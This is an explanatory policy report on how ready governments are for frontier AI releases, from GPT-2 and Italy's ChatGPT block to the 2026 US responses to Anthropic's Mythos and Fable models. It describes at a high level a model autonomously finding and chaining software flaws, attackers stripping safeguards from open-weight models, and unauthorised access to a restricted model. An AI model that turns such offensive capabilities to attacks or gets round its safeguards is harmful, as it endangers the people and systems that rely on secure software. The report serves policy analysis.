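# How ready governments are for frontier AI releases, and what precedents their responses set

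## What does it mean for a government to be ready for a new AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use at the time. The definition is relative, so the models it covers change every few months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in building them, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop them.

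Governments care about these models because dangerous skills tend to come with useful ones. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, has programming skills that turned out to include finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The harmful and helpful uses are hard to separate, since a programmer must find a flaw before repairing it.

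Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the general public. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (2026) pointed out that same month that no regulator could have stopped a wide release. By the end of June, the US government had forced one released model offline and asked a second company to hold back a launch, without a settled procedure for either.

A government is ready for a new model if it can reach a sound decision about it in the weeks, or sometimes days, available before launch. A ready government isn't necessarily strict, since it may examine a model for four days and let the launch go ahead.

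### How a model reaches its users, and what a government can reverse

In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, which stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. In a limited release, only a chosen group gets access, and wider access may or may not follow. The developer, the government or both may choose the group's members, who are usually called trusted partners. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the trained parameters that hold what it has learned, so anyone can download and run the model.

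A government can reverse a general release because someone still controls the machines that run the model. When the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, the company switched the model off for every user, then restored access on 1 July. But a shutdown can't undo what users have already done with the model, so an attacker who used it to find a flaw would still know about the flaw.

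Limited release is easier to reverse, since fewer people have access, and it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, but within weeks there were reports, noted by Just Security, that unauthorised users had got into the model. When OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models in June, it complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders as well as ordinary users.

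No government can recall open weights. It can forbid companies on its territory to host the model, but the copies remain. Attackers can also strip out the safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, therefore expect that officials may set an impossibly high bar for clearing an open model. But the review framework that the Trump administration completed in August exempts open-source models, according to Axios reporting relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). If so, the US government does not review these models before release, even though their release cannot be undone.

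### Five abilities

A government is ready for a new AI model if it can do five things: learn of the model before release, test it, decide who may act, act under lawful and proportionate powers, and explain, review and undo the action. To see what each involves, suppose a company plans to launch a model in three weeks, and its own testers discover that the model can break into well-defended office networks with little human help.

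*Learning of the model.* The testers know today, but when an official finds out depends on whether the company has a legal duty to report, a standing agreement with a government laboratory, or only an informal contact. The United States chose a voluntary arrangement. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, developers can offer the government access for up to 30 days before they give a model to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The invented company, with 21 days left, has already missed part of that window unless it postpones its launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that a voluntary system also has gaps if major developers decline to take part. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that executives who have watched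 the government react unpredictably might hesitate to report a dangerous discovery.

To test a new model, officials need access to it, people who know how to attack computers, and, most importantly, results from existing models for comparison. Suppose government testers find that the new model gets into seven out of ten practice networks. Blocking the launch would achieve little if the best model already on sale gets into six, but if that model gets into only one, the launch would change what an ordinary criminal can do. The testers must also try the new model both with its safeguards on and with them bypassed, because the results can differ greatly. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model, but the company offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners.

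*Deciding who may act.* In the invented case, the cybersecurity agency wants a delay, the economics ministry wants the launch, and the intelligence service wants to use the model first. Someone must make the final decision, and the company must know who that is. Executive Order 14409 settles part of this. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. But the order creates no power to restrict a model, so it puts nobody in charge of doing so. Restrictions have come from several parts of the government. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic the June directive, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices,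 the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In October, a White House official was still describing coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a report by The Information carried in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

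*Acting under lawful and proportionate powers.* An action is lawful if a statute gives the official the power to take it, and proportionate if it is no more restrictive than the danger requires. The invented government might ask the company to wait, require better filters, limit the model to defenders for a time, or forbid the launch. Two weeks of limited release to the makers of the affected software might be enough. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think defenders may have needed only a few weeks' lead with Mythos. A government that lacks a suitable power is likely to use an unsuitable one. The June directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, and Americans also lost access because the company could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) nonetheless supports letting the government block unsafe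 releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

*Explaining, reviewing and undoing the action.* The invented government tells the company in writing what its testers found and what change would satisfy them. A court can review the decision, and the restriction lapses after 14 days unless officials renew it with fresh reasons. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits and accountability, from discretion, which rests on relationships and often on politics. The US record is closer to discretion. Anthropic reported that the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the August framework was still unpublished. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full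 description of the tests could help attackers, but not everything needs to be secret. De Mooy points to export rules on encryption, which for decades had public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

One objection is that a government that builds these abilities will want to use them, and that restraint has often served new technologies well. Leicht and Phillips-Robins agree about restraint but still argue for preparation, because they think officials with no prepared options will crack down when something frightens them. Their argument gets some support from the events of June, when the administration shut down a model ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing of models.

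The five abilities also leave gaps, because they concern the weeks around a launch. Defences against a biological attack, such as vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, take far longer to build than a software patch. A check at launch also does not catch a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

### Legislature, regulator and executive

Three institutions share the work. A legislature creates the powers, pays for them and sets their limits, and must do so well before the three weeks begin. A regulator applies standing rules equally to all companies. In the invented case, it receives the report, judges the test results and issues the decision. The executive directs government agencies and handles the emergency, for example by warning hospitals and coordinating software repairs. Where the legislature has created no regulator for frontier models, the executive does all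 three jobs with whatever older laws are available.

The United States was roughly in that position in 2026. Bills on frontier AI had stalled in Congress, and the executive order relied on existing budgets. California and New York had passed laws requiring developers to disclose information about their frontier models, but according to Just Security, neither law lets a regulator halt a release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is one of three public bodies that appear throughout the events of 2026. It is a unit of the US Commerce Department and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with developers. Its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because in September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies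 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after their release and advises ministers on what it finds. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as part of the reorganisation described in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. Enforcement of the Act's rules for these models began in August 2026, though Just Security warned in April that the rules do not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk.

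### Legal and practical precedent

A legal precedent is a court ruling that later courts follow or must take into account. A practical precedent is an earlier action that later officials and companies copy, cite or come to expect, even without a court ruling. When OpenAI agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6, it added that this should not become the long-term default, presumably because it feared that it might. If such expectations grow so strong that developers need the government's approval in practice, although no law requires it, the result is de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already has de facto licensing. The White House denies this, and an official told Axios, for its July *Scoop* (2026) on GPT-5.6, that "No such permission is required or granted".

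### Main events, April to October 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to partners in Project Glasswing.
- 21 May: President Trump calls off the signing of an executive order on AI.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for all users.
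- 16 June: The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model.
- 25 June: Axios reports that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.
- 26 June: OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6; the government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts the export controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day.
- 9 July: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public, after further testing by CAISI.
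- 22 July: The UK government announces UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office.
- Early August: The Trump administration completes its voluntary framework and declines to publish it.
- August: Enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose models begins.
- 29 September: AI companies and Trump agree the White House accord, a set of voluntary standards that includes independent auditors.
- 4 October: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).
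- 6 October: Anthropic opens three tiers of access to its advanced cyber capabilities for qualifying security professionals.
- 12 October: The Information reports a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

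## How did governments respond to model releases before 2026?

For several years before 2026, governments responded to powerful model releases mostly by collecting promises from companies or by applying laws passed for other purposes. The strictest US measure, an executive order that required developers to report on models in training, lasted less than fifteen months, and testing agreements that neither side could enforce remained in effect after it ended.

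### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening line for a page or more, and about half its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit made sense. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the likely abuses. Because of these risks, it withheld the full model and released a much smaller one.

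OpenAI called its approach staged release. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and gave selected research partners early access to larger ones. Before the May release it considered, among other things, how easily people could misuse a model of that size and how soon others would build an equivalent.

OpenAI gathered evidence both for and against holding back the full version of GPT-2. Two findings supported caution. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had first picked out some of the better samples. Software for detecting machine-written text reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, well below the 99.9% that OpenAI thought a working system would probably need. But by August OpenAI had spoken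 with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so holding the model back gained less and less time. OpenAI published the full version later that year. Other developers had already released larger models, but OpenAI said it had completed the staged release to give the field a test case.

No government took part in OpenAI's decisions about releasing GPT-2. OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June 2019, and it urged governments to measure what such systems could do and how they spread. The United States did not set up an institute to test frontier models until 2023. Developers continued to give selected partners a model first, and Anthropic took this practice much further with Mythos Preview. One large difference is that OpenAI published weights at every stage of GPT-2's release and could not take them back.

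### Italy blocks ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 the service suffered a data breach, and ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities limit or ban such processing. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order effectively banned the service there. It took effect on receipt, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023).

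The Garante's board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April and published its terms six days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) contains nine orders, and OpenAI had to carry out seven of them by 30 April for the authority to suspend the block. The company had to explain on its website how it trained its algorithms on personal data. It also had to let people object to that use of their data, let them correct or erase false statements about themselves, stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and ask Italian users for their age. OpenAI had until mid-May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until the end of May to submit a plan for verifying users' ages.

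Italy's order changed ChatGPT for users outside Italy too. When the service returned on 28 April, OpenAI's changes included a form that let users across the European Union object to the use of their data for training (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).

Of the five abilities that make a government ready, the Garante did best on lawful powers and explanation. It acted under a statute, published its conditions with dates, and left room for appeal. It did less well on learning of the model in advance, since it stepped in after four months of public use and a breach. Its law also concerned personal data, so Article 58 would have been of little help if ChatGPT had been able to break into office networks.

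On 2 November 2024, well after the block, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month media campaign. The Garante had concluded, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the 2023 breach to it, had not shown a legal basis for training its models, and had never run the information campaign on its list of nine demands. OpenAI sued, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision.

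The reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to one lead authority, and Ireland's regulator became OpenAI's on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations completed before that date. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed, because a regulator's jurisdiction would then depend on a disputed classification of each violation. It held that the Garante should have passed the file to Ireland, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe on generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

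The judgment did not overturn the 2023 block, and the court noted that Article 66 of the GDPR allows any national authority concerned to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. That fast, temporary order changed how ChatGPT worked, but the penalty, which took a year and a half to prepare, was overturned.

### Promises to the White House

In the United States, President Biden began with voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 he brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. The most relevant to releases was to test systems before launch for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, partly with independent experts. The companies also promised to share information about risks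 with governments and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

Eight more companies joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The original July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company behind the frontier would have had almost nothing to do. In September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

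In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on them. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

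These scores reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company with excellent but secret security would get no credit for it, even though most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The lack of required disclosure is also the scheme's main weakness, because the White House created no other way to check whether companies kept their commitments. A promise that nobody can verify is of little use to an official who has three weeks to find out whether a company has properly tested a model for hacking.

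### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counted more than 100 actions in it for over 50 federal bodies. Section 4.2, the important part for frontier models, made reporting to the government compulsory.

The order published in the Federal Register (2023) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report training under way or planned, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order mentioned tests of whether a model could help someone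 make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

Until Commerce set more detailed criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. Such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, but real training runs take longer because they never reach the theoretical maximum.

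A threshold based on computing power helps a government that is short of time. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so officials could hear of a model months before launch. But computing power only approximates ability, and a model below the threshold may still be good at hacking. The June 2026 order relies instead on a classified test of cyber skill, which measures the danger more directly, but officials can run it only once there is a model to test.

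Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden used the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, emphasised his reliance on this Cold War-era statute. The act lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department explained that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know who was developing the most capable models, how reliable they were, and whether an enemy could tamper with them or use them to make weapons.

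The argument is coherent, but it relies on a law about industrial capacity to require reports on biological-weapons tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, acknowledged that the choice of statute caused some controversy. The choice also limited what the government could do, since the power to collect information doesn't include the power to delay a launch. Section 4.2 called for ongoing reports and set no checkpoint before release, although PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, later summarized the order as a requirement to test models and share the results before deployment.

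The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The Center for American Progress counts only two main categories of regulation in the order, one for AI companies and one for cloud companies, and considers both small compared with what the Trump administration assembled in 2026.

The US Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports on companies' work in the past quarter and their plans for the next six months. The executive order behind both was revoked four months later, in January 2025.

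### Testing agreements and the Seoul commitments

A government can learn from a company's reports only what the company has found. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which the Commerce Department established after Order 14110, was supposed to run its own tests. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

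Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that these agreements were not legally binding. They gave government testers access, but they gave the institute no power to delay a launch until it finished its work or to require a fix if it found a problem.

Companies had made promises to a wider group of governments at the AI Seoul Summit that May. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models. Wang and colleagues list these commitments among the main voluntary measures in AI policy. They warn that because such measures carry no penalty for falling short, a company can sign and then do only part of what it promised, or describe its work too vaguely for anyone to check.

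### The change of government in 2025

Trump had campaigned on repealing Order 14110, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration called its requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land. Three days later he signed another order that called for an AI action plan and, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, a review of everything agencies had done under Order 14110. The reporting duty depended on a president's instruction to use an old statute, so a new president could end it by revoking that instruction.

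The voluntary commitments of 2023 and the voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place. When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its core work remained much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements probably lasted because an administration hostile to regulation could keep them without regulating developers. They covered only two developers until May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated theirs.

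In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. It also set the first US restrictions on exporting model weights, which applied above a threshold of computing power, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before it would have taken effect, the research firm Kharon reported.

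The formal repeal took longer. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that Commerce withdrew a final rule from White House review in March 2026, and that the rule, as earlier described, would have rescinded parts of the Diffusion Rule. Three months later, the department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models by letter. The Diffusion Rule had many critics, but it had set a threshold that companies could read in advance.

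Other governments responded to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that drew millions of downloads within a few days. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority restricted the two Chinese companies behind it from processing Italian users' data (Garante, 2026). Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices, and in South Korea new downloads stopped temporarily after the privacy regulator intervened. These governments were mainly worried about where users' data went, and their measures were not a judgment of the model's capabilities. The measures also applied only to the service, not to copies of the weights that DeepSeek had published.

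The Trump administration set out its own policy in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The plan listed more than 90 federal actions but had no force of law, as LexBlog (2025) pointed out. Despite the revocation in January, the plan supported testing. Its aims included building what the law firm Paul Hastings called an "AI evaluations ecosystem". CAISI was to lead national security assessments of models, and regulators were to explore using evaluations when they applied existing law. The plan also encouraged open-weight models.

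These proposals covered how to measure a model but not what officials should do if a test went badly, and the plan had no legal force, so it could not give them power to act. Trump's other AI orders that year dealt with matters such as ideological bias in the models that federal agencies use and, in December, state AI laws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the following April, the federal government could examine a new model if the developer agreed, but Order 14110 no longer required developers to report one.

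### What lapsed, what survived and what came back

Trump's June 2026 order revived part of the Biden order he had revoked. PPC Land describes the new order's review as a voluntary, narrower version of Biden's requirement, without the older order's provisions on civil rights and discrimination.

| Arrangement | Basis | After January 2025 | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI's own decision | No effect | Anthropic and OpenAI began with selected partners in 2026 |
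| Italian block of ChatGPT (2023) | GDPR | No effect; the block had ended in April 2023 | The Garante restricted DeepSeek in 2025 |
| White House commitments (2023) | Company promises | Survived, without monitoring | Companies agreed new voluntary standards with Trump in September 2026 |
| Reporting duty in Order 14110 (2023) | Defense Production Act | Lapsed | Early access returned in June 2026 in voluntary form |
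| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Company promises | Did not depend on the revoked order | No direct reuse in the US actions of June 2026 |
| US testing agreements (August 2024) | Non-binding memoranda | Survived under CAISI | OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated them in May 2026 |
| Diffusion Rule's limits on model weights (January 2025) | Export control rules | Commerce dropped them before they took effect | Commerce applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter in June 2026 |
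| AI Action Plan's proposals on evaluation (July 2025) | Policy document | Began under Trump | CAISI aligned the 2026 testing agreements with the plan |

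## What did the US government do after Claude Mythos Preview was announced?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The order set up a review that developers can decline. During those eight weeks, his administration warned the big banks and objected to Anthropic's plan to give the model to more companies. It also suggested approving AI models the way it approves medicines but dropped the idea within a day, then called off a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin.

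### Why Anthropic held the model back

The OpenBSD flaw was one of three examples in Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which countless programs use to encode and decode video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. It made nearly all of its discoveries without human guidance.

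Anthropic wanted better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it offered such a capable model to everyone, and it planned to try new ones on a weaker model first. Cost may also have mattered. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, estimated in Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* that Mythos was about five times as expensive to run as Opus, Anthropic's next-best model, and that the company would have had trouble finding enough computing capacity to serve the public. A limited release might therefore have suited Anthropic even if the model had been harmless. But the model was skilled at security work. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, cites Mozilla's report that its Firefox team fixed more security bugs in April, using Mythos, than in the previous 15 months combined.

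The companies and foundations that received the model joined a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They and the roughly 40 other organisations could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws to repair in their own software and in open-source software that others depend on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. No law required any of this, and none of the named partners was a government agency.

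### What officials knew, and what they could do about it

The US government knew about Mythos Preview before it was announced. Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the government before it gave the model to anyone outside the company, according to The Hill's *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026). Those briefed included the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps banks, power companies and hospitals protect theirs. A Politico report, relayed in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*, cited one official as saying the administration had known about the model since February.

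About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies. They asked how secure the companies' models were and how to respond to cyberattacks (The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026)). Vance had championed deregulation of AI, but he grew more worried after a White House briefing on Mythos (TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*).

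On 7 April itself, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Treasury also sought access to the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems (Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*).

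Bessent became one of the most important officials in the government's response, although he did not oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) partly explains his influence by reporting that banks and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his worries about the financial system. His role also caused friction with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

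A few days after the announcement, Ball told The Hill that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". He said some officials had predicted the previous summer that AI development would level off, and were now realising that it hadn't. Ball had helped write the administration's own policy, so his judgement is hard to dismiss as partisan, although he disagreed with its treatment of Anthropic.

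In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The designation shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and required military contractors to remove its software from their work for the department. Anthropic challenged it in court. Bailey argues that the government cut itself off from information about what is coming, because a company can hardly keep officials well informed once they have labelled it a threat to national security.

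Anthropic briefed the government on Mythos, so the first of the five abilities, learning of a model before release, worked reasonably well in this case, if only because the company chose to talk. The designation did more harm afterwards, when agencies wanted to use what they had learned. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that several agencies asked the Office of Management and Budget whether they could use Mythos at all, and it replied that it was looking into it. Officials also disagreed about Anthropic's motives. One accused the company of using "fear tactics" to win friends in the government, but conceded that the government had a duty to evaluate every model.

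Federal agencies got access to Mythos Preview without any obvious plan. By 21 April the National Security Agency was using the model, even though the NSA belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. CAISI was reportedly testing it. Axios reported that CISA, which helps power plants and banks defend against cyberattacks, did not have it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. According to Defense One (2026), the agency got the model only in June, without clear guidance on how to use it.

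The White House began looking for a way around the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Wiles and Bessent met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. By the end of the month, officials were drafting an executive action that could let civilian agencies use Anthropic's models again, and reviewing possible wording with companies in what Axios called "table reads".

### The objection to 70 more organisations

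While some officials were trying to get more of the government access to Mythos, others tried to stop Anthropic from giving it to more companies. Around 50 organisations had the model by late April. Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, for a total of about 120, but the White House opposed the plan, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026).

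Officials blocked wider access partly because each additional organisation with access is another place where the model could leak or an insider could misuse it. David Sacks, a technology investor who had led AI policy in the White House, and other officials also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). They worried that more corporate users might leave too little for the government's own use.

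These reasons lead to different remedies. The government could ask Anthropic to vet new partners more carefully if the danger is leaks, or buy a guaranteed share of capacity if the worry is shortage. A statutory regulator would have had to say which concern justified the restriction, and the companies left off the list, some of which presumably had flaws to fix, could have responded. Instead, an official described the objection to reporters anonymously in April, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

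The objection did not hold the programme back for long. By June, Defense One reported, Anthropic had recently expanded Project Glasswing to more partners in industry and in other countries. Still, in April the White House had tried to influence who could use a private company's model without a law or published policy to support the attempt. Two months later, it made a similar request to OpenAI.

### Approval like a medicine, or no formal review

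In early May the administration was circulating a 16-page draft executive order. According to the Politico report that Bailey describes, it covered cybersecurity, open-weight models, federal contracts and a review of the most capable systems before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that the government was studying a process by which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

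Companies may not sell a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that trials have shown it is safe and works. Under CAISI's existing voluntary testing, an AI developer could launch a model whenever it liked, whatever the testers found. A system like the FDA's, which Hassett used as a comparison, would have required developers to get government approval first. That would almost certainly have needed a new law, because no existing statute gave any agency the power to approve AI models.

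That evening Wiles distanced the White House from the idea, saying that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Bailey also thought the comparison was a poor one. The FDA deals with stable products that scientists understand well, whereas an AI model's behaviour can shift between testing and use, and its risks are hard to measure. He instead wanted the government to be better informed through closer contact with developers, faster access to such models for CISA and the NSA, and a stronger CAISI.

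Sacks objected even to a voluntary review. He had left his White House post earlier in the year but still advised the president. He argued that the companies were already cooperating, so a formal process would add delay and help China catch up. He also feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

The White House was split into three camps, according to Politico's sources, as relayed by The Daily Beast. Sacks wanted the least government intervention. Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter control, mainly because they feared that rivals such as China would exploit advanced models. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position and favoured asking companies to show the government their models voluntarily. Hassett's remark does not fit neatly into any of these positions, and no senior official seems to have publicly defended an FDA-style system after Wiles's correction.

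Days before Trump was due to sign the AI order, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory. Republicans disagreed about whether to side with the industry or with voters worried about jobs and electricity bills, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

### The signing that Trump called off

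The order the White House planned to issue on Thursday 21 May took the middle position. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. A senior official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the order.

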